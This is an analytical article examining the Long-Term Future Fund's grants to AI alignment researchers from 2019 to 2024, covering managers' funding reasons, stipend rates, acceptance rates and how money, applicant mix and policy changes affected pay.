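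Managers could rely more on past output once they had funded people for a few years, and five of the 17 grants in 2021 went to previous recipients. They also considered the past output of researchers new to the fund. Habryka backed Alex Flint because he thought Flint's posts were unusually good at exposing hidden assumptions in how people stated alignment problems. In the July 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues, he argued that such work helped keep the field on its core problems, since easier ones bring quicker progress and more prestige. This was a reason to fund work whose results were hard to measure, though in the same year Gleave warned Collman that he would want more concrete output.

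The research direction mattered throughout, but the managers disagreed about how much. Alex Zhu put it first in 2019, while Habryka repeatedly funded Turner despite doubting his research direction. The fullest argument for a direction in 2021 supported Nick Hay's $150,000 grant to build simulated worlds in which an AI system has to learn to fit in with a group. Evan Hubinger looked for tests that AI systems would find hard for an interesting reason, so that solving them would teach researchers something about alignment. He thought fitting in was such a task because nobody can define it precisely. He also mentioned Hay's PhD and two advisers, so the idea was not the only reason he gave.

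Fund managers gave weight to training programmes from the start. In his 2019 explanations, Habryka mentioned that Wentworth and Daniel Demski had attended MIRI's summer programmes. In 2023 Larsen counted Bloom's high placing in the ARENA course in his favour. The purpose lines suggest that programmes mattered far more widely than the few writeups show. Six of the 102 grants in the 2022–23 report paid for work that began in MATS or took place within it, as did 16 of the 66 grants listed by Zhang and colleagues. But purpose lines don't give managers' reasons, and a manager may have funded a MATS graduate for other qualities.

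### Did more money change the terms?

The fund's income grew quickly from 2021. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3 million to $8 million the next year. By the end of 2021 it had received two large institutional grants, and in the December report EA Funds predicted that small donors would no longer be enough to fund its grants. Money became scarce after FTX collapsed in November 2022, and scarcer in mid-2023.

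If the money available had set researchers' pay, their annualised rates should have risen and fallen with it. Splitting the research stipends more finely gives a mixed answer:

| Decision dates | Full-time research stipends | Median annualised rate |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 2022 | 18 | $91,074 |
| November 2022 to April 2023 | 18 | $58,875 |
| May to December 2023 | 20 | $80,000 |
| January to April 2024 | 19 | $80,000 |

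The large drop in the rate after October 2022 came when we would expect it if pay depended on the fund's money. But the rate then returned to $80,000 during the months when the fund was shortest of money. In July 2023, the fund had put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its bar on hold. If pay simply followed the fund's finances, the rate would have been lowest then.

The shortage is much clearer in the share of applicants who received a grant at all. Excluding applications rejected at first glance, the acceptance rate was 54% in the second half of 2021, 50% in the following sixteen months and under 24% in the eleven months after that. Between the last two reports, grants to individual alignment researchers fell by 17%, from 6.4 a month to 5.3, while the fund's grants as a whole fell by 37%.

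A lack of money is a poor explanation for the shorter terms, because the published grant lengths fell in 2021 while the fund's income was rising.

### A different mix of applicants

The applicant pool was changing before most of the new money came. In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund received three times as many applications as in the previous round, but only twice as many good ones, judged by the managers' average scores. The fund attributed the increase largely to better outreach, especially through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

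The mix of recipients also changed. People with an earlier grant received 29% of the grants in 2021, 7% in the 2022–23 report and 26% in the next. Learning grants made up 12%, 34% and 21% of the total over the same periods. The median amount was low in 2022–23 partly because more recipients were new, and many of them needed only a few months of study money. The median rose again as the share of newcomers fell.

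This could also explain why pay recovered in 2023. If the managers turned down more beginners, the remaining grantees would have been more experienced and better paid. The rates of returning researchers, which track the same people over time, fit this explanation. Of the nine whose rates can be compared across 2022 to 2024, five took a cut and three got a rise. A more experienced group could have kept the overall median level even though several individuals were paid less.

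In the 2022–23 report, the rates for the six individual MATS alumni all fell between $80,000 and $100,000, with a median of $96,000. In the next report, the rates for the 13 full-time MATS grants with a known length ranged from $45,225 to $186,450, with a median of $70,000. More alumni applied, from more varied backgrounds and countries, and grants seem to have stopped following an informal going rate. Tighter budgets may have contributed, but it is impossible to say how much without the amounts requested.

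### New fund policy

If a policy change shortened the grants, it was most likely the switch to rolling applications in June 2021, which falls almost exactly between the five grants of a year or more and the six shorter ones. Short stipends were much less practical under the old fixed deadlines. Still, 11 grants are a small sample, and no manager said the new system was meant to shorten stipends. Newcomers may also have asked for less time, or managers may have wanted a shorter trial before committing more.

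The 70% rule is harder to test. In 2023, Caleb Parikh called it a common heuristic, especially for new and unproven grantees, and Habryka wrote that he had been using it, but neither gave a starting date. The rule does not appear in any of the 2019 to 2021 explanations covered here. If the managers adopted it around 2022, it could explain much of the rise in rates. If they had always used it informally, the rise must come from applicants with higher earning power or larger requests.

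The end of the $10,000 minimum is easier to see in the lists. Among the grants counted here, the first below $10,000 was Jativa Vega's in April 2020, and such grants were common by 2022. Ending the minimum probably held down the median amount more than any other change, though it didn't affect applicants asking for a normal stipend.

The lists can therefore show that a shortage of money made grants harder to get, and that small payments to newcomers pulled down the typical amount. But the fund's money, applicants and policy all changed between 2021 and 2023. To separate their effects on pay, an outsider would also need the rejected applications and the amounts people originally requested, and the fund published neither.
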